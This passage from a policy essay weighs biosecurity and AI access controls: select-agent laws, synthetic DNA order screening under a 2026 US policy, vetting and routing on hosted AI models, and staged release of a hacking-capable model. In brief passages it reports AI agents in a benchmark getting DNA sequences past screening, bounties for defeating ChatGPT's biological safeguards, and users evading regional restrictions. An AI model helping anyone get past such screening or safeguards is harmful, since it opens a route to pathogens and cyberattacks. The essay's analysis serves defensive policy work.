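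Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax, but only in research that did not require possessing live, virulent bacteria. This is surprising because the laws mainly restrict possession. American scientists may have avoided foreign partners out of caution, or new money at home may have made partners less necessary. Individual scientists did meet obstacles. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist who had waited nine months for a German institute to send a virus that had killed an American soldier.

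The study's most striking result concerned cost.

| Organism | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, although the laws did not apply to them, so some of the increase must have other causes. If anthrax research had followed the same trend, its output would have fallen from 17 papers per million dollars to about 11. It fell to 3, which leaves a further 3.7-fold rise in cost unexplained. The same adjustment leaves a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

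This adjustment does not account for the large increase in funding. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported that the main federal institute for infectious disease had $270 million for bioterrorism research in 2002 and expected between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003. Laboratories that receive six times as much money cannot immediately publish six times as many papers, because they first have to build rooms and hire and train people.

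Suppose there had been no new laws, anthrax funding had risen 6.5 times, and laboratories had managed only to double their output in the first few years. The number of papers per million dollars would have fallen to

17 × 2 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 5.2.

If the general trend seen in *Klebsiella* research also applied, the figure would be about 3.4, close to the 3 that Dias and colleagues found. The doubling is hypothetical, and the institute's total covered many diseases besides anthrax. Still, the surge in funding could in principle explain almost the whole fall.

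The interviews are better evidence that the laws also raised costs. Some scientists told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their research took, and that they had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Hensley said clearance to enter her laboratory had taken about a month in 1998 and now took six to nine, though the Army adds its own requirements. Morse points to other costs that the study did not separate, including animal experiments and the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. The laws probably made the work more expensive, but the fivefold figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of their effect. A better study would compare research on select agents with research on unlisted pathogens that received the same kind of new funding.

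The figures show little sign that research moved abroad. But they would not include scientists who switched to unregulated topics, and some participants in Berger and colleagues' cost study said they had seen this happen.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists no longer need a sample of a microbe to study its genes. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Before accepting an order, a careful company uses software to compare the sequence with known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software examines both the DNA and the protein it would produce. If there is a match, staff check the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose.

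The second check is necessary because vaccine laboratories often have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. A DNA company cannot distinguish them from an attacker by the sequence alone, much as an AI company cannot identify an attacker just from a question about breaking into a network. But the DNA company can delay delivery while it calls the customer's university, whereas users expect an AI model to answer within seconds.

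Synthetic DNA is an attractive place for a control. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA came out best because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs it and each order shows what the customer wants. Also, only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. The essay was written by employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds and promotes screening, so it is not neutral, but these reasons are sound.

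Gene synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily for years. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that members of an industry group formed in 2009 account for most of the world's commercial capacity. Companies outside the group can save money by skipping the checks, and any harm from a bad order falls mostly on other people.

### The American policy of November 2026

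On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains the main duties. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

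The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories do not have to comply. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require either, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science.

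Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have enough money for all its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but thought some key wording was vague and left room for orders that look harmless individually but are dangerous together. Suppliers need a lawful way to compare records to address this problem, because no company sees what a customer has bought elsewhere.

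The largest gap, common to most American life-science oversight, is that the rules do not cover companies, private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money, so these buyers can buy from anyone. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier and every buyer.

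The funding rule does have some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening in this way without a treaty. If so, the rule extends screening to business that moves abroad, whereas critics of research restrictions usually fear that work will move abroad to escape safeguards.

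### Good software and uneven use

The software is better than its reputation. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, NIST sent developers a test set without saying which sequences were dangerous. Every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous ones. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, it was usually because one tool used a different definition of danger or a different method. Designs altered by AI are harder to recognise. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* tested four tools on short pieces of such designs, after developers had updated the tools to handle them. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two improved.

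These results will not last without regular updates. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark in which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at several laboratory-related tasks, including getting sequences past screening. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of advances in assembling DNA. They work for Sentinel Bio, so this admission goes against their interest. They add that they would give the work lower priority if screening became much less reliable.

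For now, patchy use of screening is a bigger problem than weak screening software. An IFP team had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts who estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Yet *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had screening that outsiders could identify. Both findings can be true if large, careful companies handle most orders. The share of suppliers that screen matters more for security, because an attacker can choose a small supplier that doesn't.

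The IFP essay argues that screening would work even if only about 80% of suppliers did it, as long as attackers couldn't tell which ones. It compares this to a hidden tracking device for cars. Fewer than 2% of cars carried one, but theft fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison is imperfect because a professional thief takes many cars and will eventually pick one with a tracker, whereas an attacker may need only one successful order.

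Screening also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of them catches 90% of dangerous ones. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of success. If nothing happens after a refusal, the buyer can try again, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 81%. If each refusal instead has a 50% chance of leading to an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance of eventual success is at most 44%, however many attempts the buyer plans to make.

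Reporting is therefore as important as refusing. The new policy improves reporting by having verified software send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. But the policy may weaken the uncertainty that IFP relies on. Grantees must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and a public list would let everyone else find out too. A law that covered every American supplier would remove most of this problem in the United States.

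### Vetting the users of AI models

AI companies can imitate most of these controls while they host a model. They can monitor requests, close accounts, ask for proof of identity before granting access to sensitive abilities, and give approved biologists or security engineers more freedom than anonymous users. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard for biological models, because a company cannot enforce the others once it has released the weights.

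Companies also test their own safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a single method of defeating all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Companies can use such rewards to find faults before criminals exploit them, but not to measure how many attackers the safeguards stop.

Identity checks have the weakness Harris exposed in 1995. They are only as good as the supplier's effort to confirm what the customer claims. Like the select-agent rules, they also do little about an approved user who turns out to be dangerous. Monitoring can help with both problems. For example, a company may notice that a user who claimed to be a vaccine researcher never asks about vaccines.

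A company can also route a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which leaves fewer honest users without help. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 legitimate requests. If the company refuses them, 50 users get no help. If it sends them to a weaker model that can handle 70% of them, only 15 go without. An attacker whose request is routed the same way gets roughly what older or competing models already offer, so the company adds little risk. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough and the filter detects dangerous requests.

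Closing an account does little if the person can immediately open another, just as refusing a DNA order does little if another supplier will fill it. AI companies could warn each other about people they have banned for serious misuse, as DNA suppliers could compare suspicious orders. They would need to be careful, because one company's mistake could exclude an innocent researcher from every leading model.

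### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

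The selected organisations therefore had a head start of six to ten weeks. It may have been slightly longer in practice, because the dates suggest that Fable 5 was one of the two models Anthropic had to withdraw for 19 days from 12 June.

The value of a head start depends on how fast organisations make repairs and how fast their customers install them. If, for example, they fix half of the remaining faults every five weeks, they will have fixed 56% after six weeks, 75% after ten weeks and about 98% after seven months. Most of the benefit comes early, but the last faults may be in old hospital equipment or factory controls that few people know how to update.

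Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software faults, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Any practical improvement in finding faults was less certain. Attackers need to exploit faults, whereas defenders mostly need to find them, though knowing which ones are exploitable helps defenders decide what to repair first. The restriction may therefore have helped more by keeping the model from attackers than by giving it to defenders.

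The seven-month lead also roughly limits how long the restriction could have been useful. If other developers stayed on the earlier trend, they would have reached a similar ability by about November. Anthropic gave up most of that time when it released Fable 5 in June, but it kept some protection by hosting the model and diverting risky requests. The release also gave access to the many small software firms and volunteer projects that Anthropic had not selected. On balance, the staged approach was better than immediate general release. Whether two months was long enough depends on how many repairs had reached users by June, a figure that Anthropic and its partners are best placed to publish.

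### What attackers used in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

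Figures from Japan are consistent with this. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate therefore rose at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, although the count cannot show which tools the intruders used.

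The British report shows that vetting users of the best hosted models does not stop attackers from using AI, since many evidently do not need the best model. It also shows that an identity check at registration is weak evidence of who uses the account later.

The report cannot show that restrictions displaced these attackers. Some may have turned to open models after a company closed their accounts, which would be displacement. Others may have chosen the cheapest tool, or been newcomers who had never tried a hosted model. The agency also cannot count attacks that people abandoned because a company refused to help them. The recent release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights cannot have started the rise, because they became public on 4 November, about two months after it began.

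The finding that the attacks were not new in kind is mildly reassuring. If blocked attackers do move to open models but achieve less with them, their relative risk, r, is below 1, and restricting the strongest models still reduces harm. But attackers may have used familiar methods because those were enough. A better test would be to track the black-market price of access to hosted models. If buyers regularly pay much more than it costs to run a good open model, the hosted models must offer something buyers cannot easily get elsewhere, and access controls are keeping at least some of it scarce.

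Resold access is an easier problem for companies than downloaded models, which no provider monitors. When access is resold, the provider still runs the model and may notice that one account behaves like 50 different people.

### Controls that work when an ability is common

Once anyone can download an equally capable model, controls on hosted access lose most of their effect on a determined attacker, but controls on the later steps to harm can still work.

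| Control | When similar abilities are widely available | Who bears much of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | Protect stocks of rare pathogens, but do little about those found in nature | Laboratories that must pay for security and paperwork |
| DNA screening | Works whichever paper or model the buyer used, as long as the buyer needs a screened supplier | Small suppliers, and customers from little-known institutions |
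| Vetting and bans on hosted models | Stop casual misuse, but not someone who can run an open model | Independent researchers and people in excluded regions |
| Software repairs and ordinary security | Work against people and AI models alike | Organisations with few technical staff |

DNA screening is probably the most valuable of the biological controls, because it doesn't depend on keeping information secret. Gigi Gronvall told Science that screening is only one tool among many, since scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether an outbreak began in a laboratory or in nature. The equivalent in computing is routine security, and the British agency's finding is a strong reason to spend more on it.

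All of these measures cost money, and the burden is heavier for small laboratories, which pay nearly as much for security walls and guards as large ones do. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. Even so, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey said the government should regulate select agents.

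DNA companies spend more on checking customers than on screening software. IFP's essay cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A supplier with 5,000 new customers a year would save more than $64,000, which could determine whether a small company screens at all. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* also identifies cost as a major barrier to adoption.

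Cheaper checks could worsen another problem, which is that reviewers look for publications and a recognised institution, and a new laboratory in a poor country may not have these. Software that looks for the same things will reject the same people faster. Suppliers should accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a national health ministry or a local biosafety officer, and tell rejected customers how to appeal. Zakaria and colleagues note that the reason many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen is that their governments have not yet considered the subject, not that anyone opposes it. Free software and help with certification would probably achieve more there than threatening to exclude those suppliers from the American market.

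AI companies exclude people more bluntly when they block whole regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had evaded its biological safeguards, including its restrictions on where its models are available. It described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. Some of these restrictions may be justified on other grounds, but a scientist with a legitimate project and no lawful way to apply has a reason to use a false location or an open model. In either case, the company learns nothing useful about the work. If a vetted programme accepted individual applications from those regions, where the law allows it, honest scientists would have less reason to hide and the company would see more of their research.
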